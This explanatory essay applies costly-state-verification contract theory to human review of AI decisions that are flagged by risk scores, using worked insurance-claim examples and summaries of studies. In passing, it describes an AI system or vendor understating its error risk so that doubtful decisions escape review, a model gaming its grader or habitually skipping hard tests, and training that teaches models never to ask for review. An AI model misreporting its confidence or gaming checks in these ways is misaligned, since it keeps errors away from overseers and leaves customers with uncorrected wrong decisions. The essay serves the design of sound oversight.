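# Costly state verification and human review of flagged AI decisions

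## What is costly state verification, and how does it apply to AI decisions?

Costly state verification is a family of models in contract theory, the part of economics that studies agreements between parties who hold different information. One party knows a fact that matters to both and reports it to the other, who can verify it only by paying for a check. The two agree in advance which reports will be checked. Economists first used these models to explain loans and insurance policies. The same problem arises when an organisation lets an AI system decide most cases alone and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Reviewing every case would cost too much, and the organisation relies largely on the system's own signals to choose which cases to review.

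### Townsend's two cases

The economist Robert Townsend introduced the original model in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) to explain why real contracts are simpler than the theory of the time predicted. Under that theory, people who want to share risk should make payments depend on whatever happens. But closely held firms issue bonds that pay a fixed sum unless the firm goes bankrupt, and insurance policies leave small losses uncovered. Townsend's explanation was that a payment can depend on an event only if both sides can establish that it happened, which costs money.

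In one version of the model, an investor puts money into a firm's project. The return is random, and only the firm sees it. If the contract gave the investor a share of the announced return, the firm would announce a low one and keep the difference. The investor could send in auditors every time, but their fees would reduce the amount left to share.

In the other version, a person buys insurance against a loss of uncertain size. Only the insured person knows how large the loss was, and the temptation here is to exaggerate it. The insurer can pay to have the damage assessed. This is mathematically the same problem as the firm's. In both, one party observes a random amount *y* between a lowest value α and a highest value β. The firm's return is *y*, while the insured person's loss is β − *y*, so a low *y* means heavy damage.

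In this model, the parties fix a contract before anyone observes *y*. The contract consists of a transfer rule *g*(*y*), which sets what the informed party pays for each value of *y*, and a verification region *S*, the set of values for which a check takes place. After observing *y*, the informed party announces whether there will be a check, much as a firm declares bankruptcy or a policyholder files a claim. A check reveals *y* without error, uses resources, and triggers the agreed transfer. Without a check, the informed party pays the least that the contract allows. Townsend charges the cost of the check to the informed party, but remarks that this is no real restriction because the contract's terms can pass the cost on.

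Townsend calls a contract "consistent" (now usually "incentive compatible") if the informed party, following its own interest, asks for a check exactly when the contract calls for one and then pays what it owes. A contract that simply shares whatever profit the firm reports fails this test. Townsend showed that the best contracts that pass it require checks only when returns are low or losses are large.

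### The same elements in flagged review

The vocabulary carries over to AI oversight almost term by term.

| Term | Meaning | Firm and investor | Flagged AI review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer (principal) | The party that delegates decisions and can pay for checks | The outside investor | The organisation that deploys the AI |
| System (agent) | The party that decides and reports | The firm | The model, its vendor or the unit that runs it |
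| State | The fact that the system knows and the overseer does not | The project's return | How likely a decision is to be wrong |
| Report | What the system communicates about the state | Full payment, or a declaration of default | A risk score or a request for review |
| Review (verification) | A costly check that reveals the state | An audit | A person's examination of the case |
| Flag | The event that sends a case to review | Default | A score past the threshold, or a request |
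| Threshold | The value of the report at which review begins | The point at which the firm declares default | The score at which software routes a case to a person |
| Verification region | The set of states in which review takes place | Returns low enough for default | Error probabilities high enough for a flag |
| Incentive compatible | Said of a rule under which truthful reporting serves the system best | Default never pays for a firm with a high return | Hiding a doubtful decision brings the system no gain |
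| Commitment | The overseer's ability to carry out the announced rule even when a given review no longer pays | Auditors come after every default | Reviewers examine every flagged case, on busy days too |

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) formalises flagged review. An AI system proposes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can come from the model that made the decision or from a separate verifier model. When the score falls below a threshold, an expert examines the proposal and accepts or corrects it. The organisation finds out about an error only if an expert has examined the decision.

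Gibbs and colleagues adjust the threshold as audits uncover errors, add some random spot checks, and prove a limit on the share of errors that go undetected, however the scores are produced. Their setting does not include a system with interests of its own, whereas Townsend asks how an informed party will choose its reports once it knows what each report leads to.

Some of the information an AI system holds is hidden from its overseer. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) point to the text in an agent's context window, the computation inside its parameters, and reasoning it never displays. An overseer could read part of this, but doing so is costly, and the cost rises with volume. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) expects monitoring to be especially costly where agents work at superhuman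 speed and scale.

The analogy is looser here because a review reveals less than an audit does. An audit establishes the number the firm was supposed to report, while a person who reviews an AI decision learns only whether it was right, not how likely it was to be wrong. If the system put the error probability at 2% and the decision turns out to be wrong, the report may still have been honest, because about two in every hundred such decisions should be wrong. Exposing false scores therefore takes many reviews. If 60 out of 500 decisions with a score of 2% prove wrong, when we would expect about 10 if the scores were honest, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation. The basic model ignores this and treats each review as revealing the state.

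Applying costly state verification to AI decisions also assumes that the system knows the state. A firm can read its own accounts, but a language model may have a poor estimate of its own reliability. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals and judgments about toxic comments, and then choose between acting on the prediction and escalating to a person. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated when it had no outside evidence about that accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loan applications and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

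Stronger models have appeared since, so the exact figures may not apply to them, but the difficulty remains because no incentive can make a system reveal information it does not have. Kolt makes the related point that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, whereas agency theory was developed to deal with people who have the wrong motives.

### Who the agent is, and how a model responds to incentives

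The theory requires an agent that stands to gain or lose from what it reports. Several parties in an AI deployment fit that description, including the vendor. A vendor that charges for each case settled without human help earns less whenever its product flags a case. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) models roughly this kind of agent, which chooses the language model for a task and how much computing to spend on it, while the overseer can pay a fixed cost to observe the quality of the output. The overseer in that model checks every round, so the cost of checking affects only whether a contract is worth having. In costly state verification, the overseer can check some cases and leave others unchecked.

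The agent may also be part of the organisation. A claims department that has an automation target and pays for the reviewers from its own budget has reasons to prefer a scoring tool that flags few cases. Townsend also mentions that corporations monitor internal divisions partly by random checks.

Vendors and departments respond to money, but the model itself may not. Kolt argues that bonuses and penalties work by harnessing self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), an overseer who wants to realign a model's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds as people do.

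Some evidence suggests that models don't respond to incentives as people do. The formal agent in Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) behaves like Townsend's firm, claiming success every time if it earns any bonus for claimed success and nobody checks. But in an experiment with 240 runs on 60 tasks, adding incentive language to the prompts of two real models had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. The experiment was small, and the result concerns task success rather than honest reporting. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju got mixed results from a more informative prompt, which stated that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation. With little or no extended reasoning, the prompt raised GPT-5-mini's rate of correct choices from 64.7% to 75.8%, but raised the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's only from 62.0% to 63.9%. After further training on worked examples of the cost calculation,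 the Qwen model almost always chose correctly.

Incentives reach a model mainly through training. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can end up behaving as if it wanted the score, even though it doesn't receive the score as an employee receives a wage and need not calculate anything about it. If outputs that don't raise a flag score higher, training tends to produce a model that flags less.

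*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses a closely related problem. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, which is always higher than the zero for admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know". If "I don't know" is replaced by "send this to a person", the same scoring trains a system never to ask for review.

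Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to announce the penalty. For a confidence target *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the expected score from answering, *p* − 9(1 − *p*), is positive only when *p* exceeds 0.9. A model that maximises its expected score will then answer when it is at least 90% sure and abstain otherwise, which makes the marking scheme incentive compatible. The argument establishes which response scores best, but not how strongly training has pushed actual models towards it.

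Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made a more direct measurement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents stated that the grader in training rewards a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose preference influences the model more. The researchers repeated this at several stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. The grader's influence tended to grow during the run, while that of the other authorities stayed comparatively flat.

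Højmark and colleagues add that a model can exploit a scoring scheme through a narrow habit, such as always marking difficult software tests to be skipped, without reasoning about reward. The difference matters to an overseer about to change a review rule, because a habit will probably persist until someone retrains the model, while a model that tracks what its grader rewards might alter its reports as soon as it learns of the new rule.

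### What the basic model assumes

Townsend's basic model makes several simplifying assumptions that later models relax. In the basic model, whoever checks a report always finds the truth. Reports cost nothing to make, whether true or false, so only the contract's checks and payments discourage lying. Both sides know in advance how likely each value of the state is, though only one sees the actual value.

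The model assumes that the overseer's promise to review is binding, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. By the time a firm defaults, the threat of an audit has already deterred firms with high returns from defaulting. The audit would still reveal the exact return, on which the payment depends, but it costs money, and both sides might do better by settling on a sum without it. The model rules out such a settlement. It also assumes that the parties to the contract control the checking, which may not be true in an office where individual employees use AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) contrasts the two situations. In its model, the worker, not the institution, decides how hard to check the AI's output, and the chance of catching an error depends on that effort.

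The economic model also assumes that the parties can make payments that depend on the report and on what a check finds. An insurer can write such terms into a vendor's contract, but it cannot pay an AI model. The nearest substitute is the AI model's scores in training. Finally, the economic model assumes a single period, with one draw of the state, one report and one settlement. A deployed AI system makes decisions day after day, so each side can learn how the other behaves.

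### A running example

In a hypothetical example, an insurance company, the overseer, uses an AI system to decide 1,000 claims a day. The hidden fact is the chance that the system has decided a claim wrongly, whereas in Townsend's insurance case it is the size of the customer's loss. The system has an exact figure for this chance for every claim. The company knows only that the chances are spread evenly from 0 to 20% across a day's claims. A wrong decision costs the company $200. A review costs $20, and the reviewer corrects any error in the claim.

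The average error probability is 10%, so the system gets about 100 of its 1,000 daily claims wrong. If the company reviews nothing, those errors cost 100 × $200 = $20,000. If it reviews every claim, it eliminates the errors but pays 1,000 × $20 = $20,000 for the reviews. Reviewing a random half costs $10,000 and leaves about 50 errors, which cost another $10,000. Random review doesn't lower the total because each review costs $20 and prevents, on average, 10% of a $200 loss, which is also $20.

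The system's private information could break this tie. A decision with an 18% chance of error has an expected loss of $36, so a $20 review is worthwhile. At 2%, the expected loss is $4, and the same review wastes $16. A company that received honest scores could review only the decisions whose expected loss exceeds $20. But if the vendor earns a dollar for every claim that goes through without review, it gains by scoring the 18% claim at 2%. The company sees only the score, so it skips a review it should have done.

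## Why review only the reports that cross a threshold?

In the running example, the vendor gains by scoring a doubtful claim as safe. The firm in Townsend's model is similarly tempted to announce a low return. Yet under the best contract, the firm announces its returns truthfully even though nobody checks the higher ones. This works because the firm pays the most when it makes the announcement that nobody checks. Many AI deployments do the opposite, with no penalty to the system for the decisions that nobody reviews.

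### What the firm pays with and without a review

Suppose a firm's return is $40,000, $60,000, $80,000 or $100,000, each equally likely, and the investor has agreed not to check the two highest. The contract sets the payment at $30,000 if the return is $80,000 and $45,000 if it is $100,000. A firm that earned $100,000 will then report $80,000 and save $15,000. The firm will always pay the smallest amount set for any unchecked return, so the contract may as well set a single amount, *C*, for all of them.

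The contract must also make the firm willing to ask for a review when its return is low. The firm can avoid a review by paying *C*, so its payment after a review plus the review fee must total less than *C*. If *C* is $30,000 and the fee is $5,000, the payment after a review must be below $25,000. If that payment were $27,000, asking for a review in a bad year would cost the firm $32,000, so it would pay the $30,000 instead.

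Townsend's Lemma 2.1 states that a contract is incentive compatible exactly when it meets both conditions:

- *g*(*y*) = *C* for every return *y* outside the verification region *S*
- *g*(*y*) + review cost < *C* for every return *y* inside *S*

The inequality is strict because Townsend assumes that a firm with nothing to gain from an audit doesn't ask for one. A firm with a high return has no reason to ask either, because the audit would reveal the return and the firm would owe *C* plus the audit fee.

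We lose nothing by considering only contracts of this kind. Both parties can predict how the firm will respond to any contract, including one that tempts it to lie, so they can replace that contract with one that openly prescribes what would have happened anyway (Townsend's Lemma 2.2).

### Why the reviews fall on the lowest returns

The two conditions don't determine which returns the investor should check. A contract could satisfy them even if the investor checked only middling returns. Townsend's main result is that under the best contract, the investor checks every return below some value γ and none above it.

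The reason is risk. Suppose the investor audits only one of the same four returns, with *C* at $30,000. After an audit, the firm pays $10,000 plus the $5,000 fee. The table compares what the firm keeps if the investor audits the $60,000 return with what it keeps if the investor audits the $40,000 return.

| Return | Firm keeps, audit at $60,000 | Firm keeps, audit at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 |
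| $60,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |
| $80,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| $100,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Average | $43,750 | $43,750 |

Under either arrangement, the investor receives $25,000 on average and an audit takes place a quarter of the time. But auditing the lowest reports raises the firm's worst outcome from $10,000 to $25,000. A firm that dislikes risk therefore prefers this arrangement, and the investor loses nothing by agreeing to it.

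Townsend's proof of Proposition 3.2 applies the same argument to the general case. He starts with a contract whose verification region is not at the bottom of the range, then moves the region down without changing its total probability. Expected audit costs and the investor's expected payment stay the same, but the firm's income becomes less variable, so the original contract was not the best one. The proof assumes a fixed audit cost and a risk-neutral investor. The verification region has the same shape in Proposition 3.1, where the audit cost rises with the size of the insurance payment. In an insurance policy, the difference between the highest value β and the threshold γ is the deductible, and customers do not claim for losses smaller than this.

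### Why debt keeps the number of reviews down

Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, derived a similar contract without assuming that the firm dislikes risk. In their basic case, both parties care only about average returns, and the firm has limited liability, so it can never pay more than it has. The best contract is then standard debt, in which the firm owes a fixed sum *R* and defaults only if it cannot pay. If it defaults, the investor takes everything left after the auditors' fee.

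Attar and Campioni set out the argument in steps in *Costly State Verification and Debt Contracts*. The payment without an audit must be a constant, *R*, for the reason Townsend gave. Auditing a firm that could have paid *R* wastes the fee, so the investor should audit only when the return is below *R*. The last step is that the investor should take everything after a default, which is less obvious and easier to see with numbers.

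Suppose the return is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, an audit costs $5,000, and the investor needs $30,000 on average after paying for audits. A debt of $40,000 is enough. The firm defaults 40% of the time. In those cases it has $20,000 on average, so the investor gets an average of $15,000 after paying for the audit. The other 60% of the time, the investor gets the full $40,000. The investor's overall average is 0.4 × $15,000 + 0.6 × $40,000 = $30,000.

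Now suppose the investor takes only half of what a defaulting firm has. The fixed payment then has to rise to $60,000 to make up the difference. The firm defaults 60% of the time, and the investor's average is 0.6 × $10,000 + 0.4 × $60,000, which is again $30,000. Average spending on audits rises from $2,000 to $3,000, and the firm bears the increase, keeping $17,000 on average instead of $18,000. Villamil (2005) sketches the general proof along these lines in *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt*. Any rival contract that gives the investor the same expected return needs a higher fixed payment, so it leads to more defaults and more audits.

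If the firm is risk-averse, taking everything is too harsh, and Attar and Campioni note that the best contract then leaves it a fixed positive amount after default. Audits are worth having in either case. Lacker's *Why Is There Debt?* (1991) describes a farmer who borrows grain and can hide part of the next harvest from a lender who cannot check it. The fixed repayment then cannot exceed the smallest possible harvest. In the example above, the smallest return is zero, so without audits the investor could count on no repayment and would not lend.

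All these results assume that a given report is either always reviewed or never reviewed. Townsend found that choosing at random whether to review a report could work better, and Lacker calls the restriction ad hoc. *Disputes, debt, and equity* (Duncan and Nolan, 2019) gives some grounds for keeping the restriction. When an audit's findings are only weakly related to the truth, standard debt is the best contract even for a lender who could commit to random audits. A single review of an AI decision resembles such an audit because it reveals very little about whether the score was honest.

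### The tempting report in AI oversight

A firm that lies will report a low return, and auditors check low returns. An AI system or its operator usually has the opposite incentive. Flagging a decision delays it, may lead to an override and counts against an automation target, while an unflagged decision goes through. The incentive is therefore to hide doubt, and reports that hide it are not reviewed. Reviewers spend their time on reports that admit doubt, which the system and its operator had little reason to fake.

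In general, the principal should check the reports that an agent would want to make falsely. Whether those are the high or the low reports depends on what the agent wants. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) considers a principal who has positions to fill but can make only a few checks, and agents who all want a position. Under one of the optimal rules, when positions outnumber the remaining checks, the principal verifies an agent only if the reported value is *above* a cut-off, since a lower report would not get the agent a position, and gives the agent the position if the report proves true.

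In the running example, this rule would send reviewers to the claims that the vendor scored as safe, where a review is worth least if the vendor scored them honestly. A lender has two reasons to check reports of low returns. A firm with a low return needs relief from the fixed payment, and a dishonest firm would also report a low return. In AI oversight, the two reasons for checking apply to different decisions. Reviewers correct the most errors among the risky decisions but can catch false reports only among the supposedly safe ones, so a threshold on the risk score helps only with correcting errors.

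This is enough when nobody gains from a false score. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a small language model that keeps a running estimate of its own chance of success and hands the task to a stronger model when that is likely to give a better result. The best rule is again a threshold. How well it performs depends on calibration, meaning whether tasks with an estimated 80% chance of success do succeed about 80% of the time. The vendor in the running example, however, earns a dollar for every unreviewed claim and faces no penalty for a false score, so it will score every claim below the threshold, and the company will be left with all 100 daily errors.

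Lending also differs from AI oversight because insolvency can force a borrower to default. A firm with $20,000 cannot pay a debt of $40,000, however badly the investor will treat it for defaulting. This is why the investor in Gale and Hellwig's model can take everything without discouraging honest defaults. Nothing similar forces an AI system to flag a case. It can give an 18% claim a score of 2% as easily as an honest score, so harsh treatment of flagged cases discourages honest flags. If every flag counts as a failure in the vendor's performance review, the company will see fewer flags, whether or not there are fewer doubtful decisions.

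### Making a flag pay for the party that raises it

Lemma 2.1 suggests making the system better off flagging a case than staying silent, even after counting the delay and the risk of an override. If silence carries no penalty, the overseer has to reward flags or penalize silence. Townsend's contract penalizes silence by charging the constant *C*.

The insurance company could charge its vendor $10 for every unflagged claim while still paying the vendor $1 for it, so not flagging a claim would cost the vendor $9, whatever the true risk. If the vendor flags a claim, it doesn't earn the $1, and it still pays the $10 unless the review finds that the chance of error was above 10%. At 10%, the expected loss from a claim equals the $20 cost of reviewing it. The vendor would therefore flag the 18% claim, which costs it nothing, but not a 2% claim, which would cost it $10 to flag and only $9 to leave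 unflagged. The company can make up the vendor's losses with a flat fee for every claim, flagged or not, without changing which claims the vendor flags.

This version relies on a review that reveals the chance of error. A real reviewer finds out only whether the decision was right, so the company would have to collect the charge only when a flagged decision turns out to be right. The decision on the 18% claim has an 82% chance of being right, so flagging it costs the vendor $8.20 on average, while flagging the 2% claim costs $9.80. Not flagging a claim still costs $9, so the vendor still does best by flagging exactly the claims above 10%.

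But the incentive to flag is now fragile. The vendor used to save $9 by flagging the 18% claim and now saves 80 cents. If the payment for an unreviewed claim rose from $1 to $2, leaving a claim unflagged would cost the vendor $8, and no claim with an error probability below 20% would be worth flagging, which rules out every claim in this example. The scheme also rewards mistakes, because a vendor that deliberately gets a claim wrong and then flags it pays nothing. The company would therefore need another way to hold the vendor to a standard of accuracy.

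The constant can be a fixed, cautious way of treating every unflagged case instead of a sum of money. For instance, the company could hold all unflagged payouts for three days and cap them at $500, and pay immediately and in full only after a review. A claims department that wants to settle claims quickly would then have a reason to ask for reviews.

The treatment of unflagged claims must not depend on what the system reports about itself. If the company released the money at once whenever the system reported 99% confidence, a department in a hurry would want every claim to have that score, just as every unaudited firm would report whichever return costs it least. The company can safely use facts it can see without the system, such as the size of the claim or the age of the policy. So two unflagged claims of the same size and type should get the same treatment, even if the system reports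 much higher confidence in one of them.

A fixed treatment applies to safe cases too, so customers with simple claims would wait three days for no reason connected with their own claims. It may also bring the wrong cases to review. In the debt contract, the fixed payment is hardest on firms with low returns, which are the firms the investor wants to audit. But a three-day hold is hardest on urgent claims and a $500 cap is hardest on large ones, and neither group necessarily contains the most errors. A $300 claim with an 18% chance of error falls under the cap, so the department has no reason to flag it. The fixed treatment selects the right cases only if it becomes more burdensome as the chance of error rises.

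One way to get closer to this is to let customers contest a decision during the three-day waiting period and to count each successful complaint against the department. Staying silent about a decision would then carry a larger expected penalty when the decision is likely to be wrong. This would work better for claims the system wrongly refused than for claims it wrongly paid, since few customers complain about money they should not have received.

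A system can also flag too much. In Townsend's model, the firm pays for the audit, which stops it from asking for one needlessly. A company that employs its own reviewers bears that cost, like the overseer in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. This reduces the incentive to withhold honest flags, but also the incentive to avoid needless ones. A vendor that paid a penalty for unreviewed errors and nothing for reviews would do best to flag all 1,000 claims, and the company would again spend $20,000 a day on reviewers.

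### Whether models ask when asking pays

Charges and holds of this kind can influence a vendor or a department, but the available experiments suggest that making a flag worthwhile at the moment of decision is not enough to get the model itself to raise one.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested agents in a setting where asking for help clearly improved their chances of success. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agents could use a tool to question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing piece whenever they asked about it. Agents had to fill every gap to pass a task, and guessing almost never worked.

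With all the information it needed, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks within three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it resolved about 61% of the gaps and solved 39.3% of the tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3% and resolved 14% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, none of the four models tested solved more than 10% when it had to ask. Stronger models have since come out, but these could already do the work once they had the facts.

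Trinh and colleagues partly blame benchmarks that reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues do. But the failures had more than one cause. Some agents were confident in a wrong belief and never noticed that anything was missing, which incentives can't do much to fix. Others recognised their uncertainty but went ahead anyway and made errors.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) separated the effect of stating an incentive from the effect of training on it. They first told eleven leading models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know". The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, while more than 10% of their answers were wrong. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 made almost no difference, even though at 100 a model that gets one answer in ten wrong would have scored far better by never answering.

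They then trained models with this penalty. A correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost λ points. This is Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme in different notation. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1 and about 91% for λ = 10. A small model trained on logic puzzles with λ = 0 almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its errors fell below 2%. The effect was weaker on competition mathematics, where a larger model's wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 2.75% as λ rose from 0 to 10, while its abstentions rose from almost none to 34%.

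This training scheme reverses Townsend's arrangement. Townsend's firm pays a constant if it does not ask for a review, and auditors check it if it does. In training, the model gets a constant score of 0 if it asks to be excused, and the grader checks every answer it gives. This addresses the tempting report, because the grader examines every "all clear". Checking every answer is practical only because training problems come with known answers, so each check takes almost no effort. Once the model is deployed, each check takes a reviewer's time, and the overseer depends on the model's trained habit carrying over to new cases. There is some evidence that it does. Mohamadi and colleagues found the same trade-off between errors and abstentions when they trained a model on one set of medical questions and tested it on another.

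Training can also make a model too cautious. At λ = 20, the model in the logic experiment stopped answering. More moderate incentives can avoid this. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Trinh and colleagues discourage excessive asking through their score, the harmonic mean of the share of gaps that an agent resolves and the share of its questions that are relevant. An agent that resolves four out of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. After they trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score, it asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. The deduction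 for irrelevant questions serves the same purpose as the audit fee in Townsend's contract, which keeps firms with good returns from asking for a review.

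## How do review costs and system accuracy set the number of reviews?

Suppose charges or training have removed the incentive to understate the chance of error, so the insurance company's system reports it accurately for every claim. The company still has to decide how many claims to review. A review prevents an expected loss of *p* × *H*, where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong and *H* is the harm from a wrong decision. If a review costs *c*, it is worth doing when *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*H*.

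If an error does $200 of harm and a review costs $20, the threshold is 10%. Half of the 1,000 daily claims are above it, so the company spends $10,000 on 500 reviews. The other 500 claims have an average error probability of 5%, so about 25 of them are wrong, at a cost of $5,000. The total is $15,000, compared with $20,000 for reviewing every claim, no claims or a random half. Moving the threshold either way would raise the total. Just below 10%, for example, catching one $200 error takes more than ten reviews on average, which cost over $200.

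Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out this rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. If an error costs 1 and a rejection costs *c*, the system should reject any input whose most likely label has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. The insurance company's review costs a tenth as much as an error, so under Chow's rule a person should review any claim whose most likely label has a probability of 90% or less. Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of inputs that the system rejects at each threshold. The company could use this to estimate how many unreviewed claims the system got wrong, without opening them, but only if the reported probabilities are right.

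Later versions let the harm and the review cost vary from case to case. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), a system should reject when the expected loss from its best available answer exceeds the cost of rejecting. A $20 review is therefore justified for a 2% chance of wrongly paying $5,000, where the expected loss is $100, but not for an 18% chance of wrongly paying $100, where it is $18. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives Chow's rule with a rejection cost that depends on the input. If a complicated claim needs a $60 review and an error would cost $200, review is justified when the chance of error exceeds 30%.

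Machine-learning research on "learning to defer" also considers how well the human reviewer will do. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with first framing the problem this way. Early versions jointly train the model and the rule for handing over cases. A system should keep even a doubtful case if the reviewer would do no better, so when reviewers miss more errors, a case should be more doubtful before the system hands it over.

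### What happens when reviews become cheaper or dearer

If the price of a review falls from $20 to $10, the threshold drops to 5%. The company then reviews 750 claims for $7,500 and lets through about six errors, which cost $1,250. The total cost of reviews and errors falls from $15,000 to $8,750.

The number of reviews always falls as the price rises, but total spending on reviews does not always fall. At $30 a review, the threshold is 15% and the company reviews 250 claims, which again costs $7,500. At $40, it reviews nothing. A review budget is therefore a poor measure of oversight, since $7,500 can pay for 750 reviews at $10 each or 250 at $30.

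Experiments with learning to defer show how steeply the number of reviews can fall as the fee for each one rises. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) tested a forecasting system that could pay a fee to consult outside experts. It consulted them every time when the fee was zero, 75.3% of the time at a fee of 0.4, 39.9% at 1.6, 13.7% at 3.2 and never at 6.4. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) simulated a language model whose wrong answers cost 2 units each. Raising the review fee from 0 to 1 cut the share of queries sent to an expert from 48.7% to 18.7% and the share answered correctly from 90.0% to 80.2%. At a fee of 3, a review cost more than any error, so the system sent nothing to an expert and accuracy fell to the model's own 67.8%. The researchers built both systems to weigh the fee against the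 benefit, so the results don't show whether managers would do the same.

### What happens when the system improves

Now suppose that reviews still cost $20 but a better model lowers the error probabilities to between 0 and 10%. The threshold stays at 10%, because it depends only on the cost of a review and the harm from an error. No claim now exceeds it, so the company stops reviewing claims. The average error probability is 5%, so the system still makes about 50 errors a day, at a cost of $10,000.

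| Error probabilities | Cost of a review | Reviews a day | Errors that get through | Total daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | $20 | 500 | 25 | $15,000 |
| 0–20% | $10 | 750 | 6 | $8,750 |
| 0–15% | $20 | 333 | 33 | $13,333 |
| 0–10% | $20 | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| 0–5% | $20 | 0 | 25 | $5,000 |

The company is better off by $5,000 a day, but twice as many errors get through. The old system made about 100 errors, and reviewers caught 75 of them. The new one makes 50, and reviewers catch none. The number that get through falls back to 25 only when the system improves again, to a maximum error probability of 5%.

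In this model, a careful overseer would choose to review fewer decisions as the AI improves, so a predicted decline in human oversight is not by itself evidence that something has gone wrong. The decline still hurts customers who receive wrong decisions that a reviewer would have corrected under the old system, unless the company compensates them in full.

An overseer that has to meet an error limit would choose differently. If a regulator allowed no more than 25 uncaught errors a day, the company would have to review every claim with an error probability above roughly 7.1% under the improved system, or about 293 claims. The last of these reviews would cost $20 and prevent an expected loss of only about $14. Better accuracy would still reduce the number of reviews from 500 to 293.

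In a model by Athey and colleagues (2020), which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) summarise in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, oversight shrinks for another reason, because workers have less reason to put effort into finding information that would improve a decision if an AI system makes it often enough. The organisation may then do better to leave the decision with people, or even to limit spending on the system's reliability, although the AI predicts more accurately. Reduced effort loses useful information in that model, but stopping the reviews in the insurance example does not, because the company already knows every error probability.

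In practice the company would have to learn those probabilities, and reviews are one of the main ways to do so. The system that Saketos and colleagues studied gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. If a few early results make the model look more accurate than it is, the system stops sending similar cases for review, and the overestimate is never corrected. Their algorithm guards against this by using the lowest accuracy that the evidence reasonably allows, which leads to extra reviews at first. In a test on 100,000 rounds of medical exam questions, it cost about 100 units more than a policy given the true accuracies from the start, while an algorithm without this safeguard cost about 2,237 units more. An insurer that stopped all reviews because its system had improved would be similarly slow to notice if the system got worse.

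### More harm per error and more decisions

Companies often give a better system more important work. If error probabilities are spread evenly between zero and *m*, the share of claims worth reviewing is 1 − *c*/(*mH*), or zero if that number is negative. Halving *m* and doubling *H* leaves the share unchanged. So if the insurance company lets the improved system decide claims where an error costs $400, the threshold falls to 5% and the number of daily reviews returns to 500. Whether human oversight declines depends on whether accuracy improves faster than the stakes grow.

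More decisions don't change the threshold if the company can hire more reviewers at the same price. With 2,000 claims a day from the original system, it would review 1,000 and let through 50 errors. If it had stopped reviewing because every claim's error probability was below 10%, it would still review nothing at ten times the volume, even though the errors would then cost $100,000 a day.

A shortage of reviewers can also limit the number of reviews. Suppose the company has 2,000 claims but can review only 500. It should review the riskiest quarter, which means raising the threshold to 15%. About 112 errors then get through. The company acts as if each review cost $30, which is $10 more than the actual cost. That $10 is the net gain it gives up by leaving the next claim in line unreviewed.

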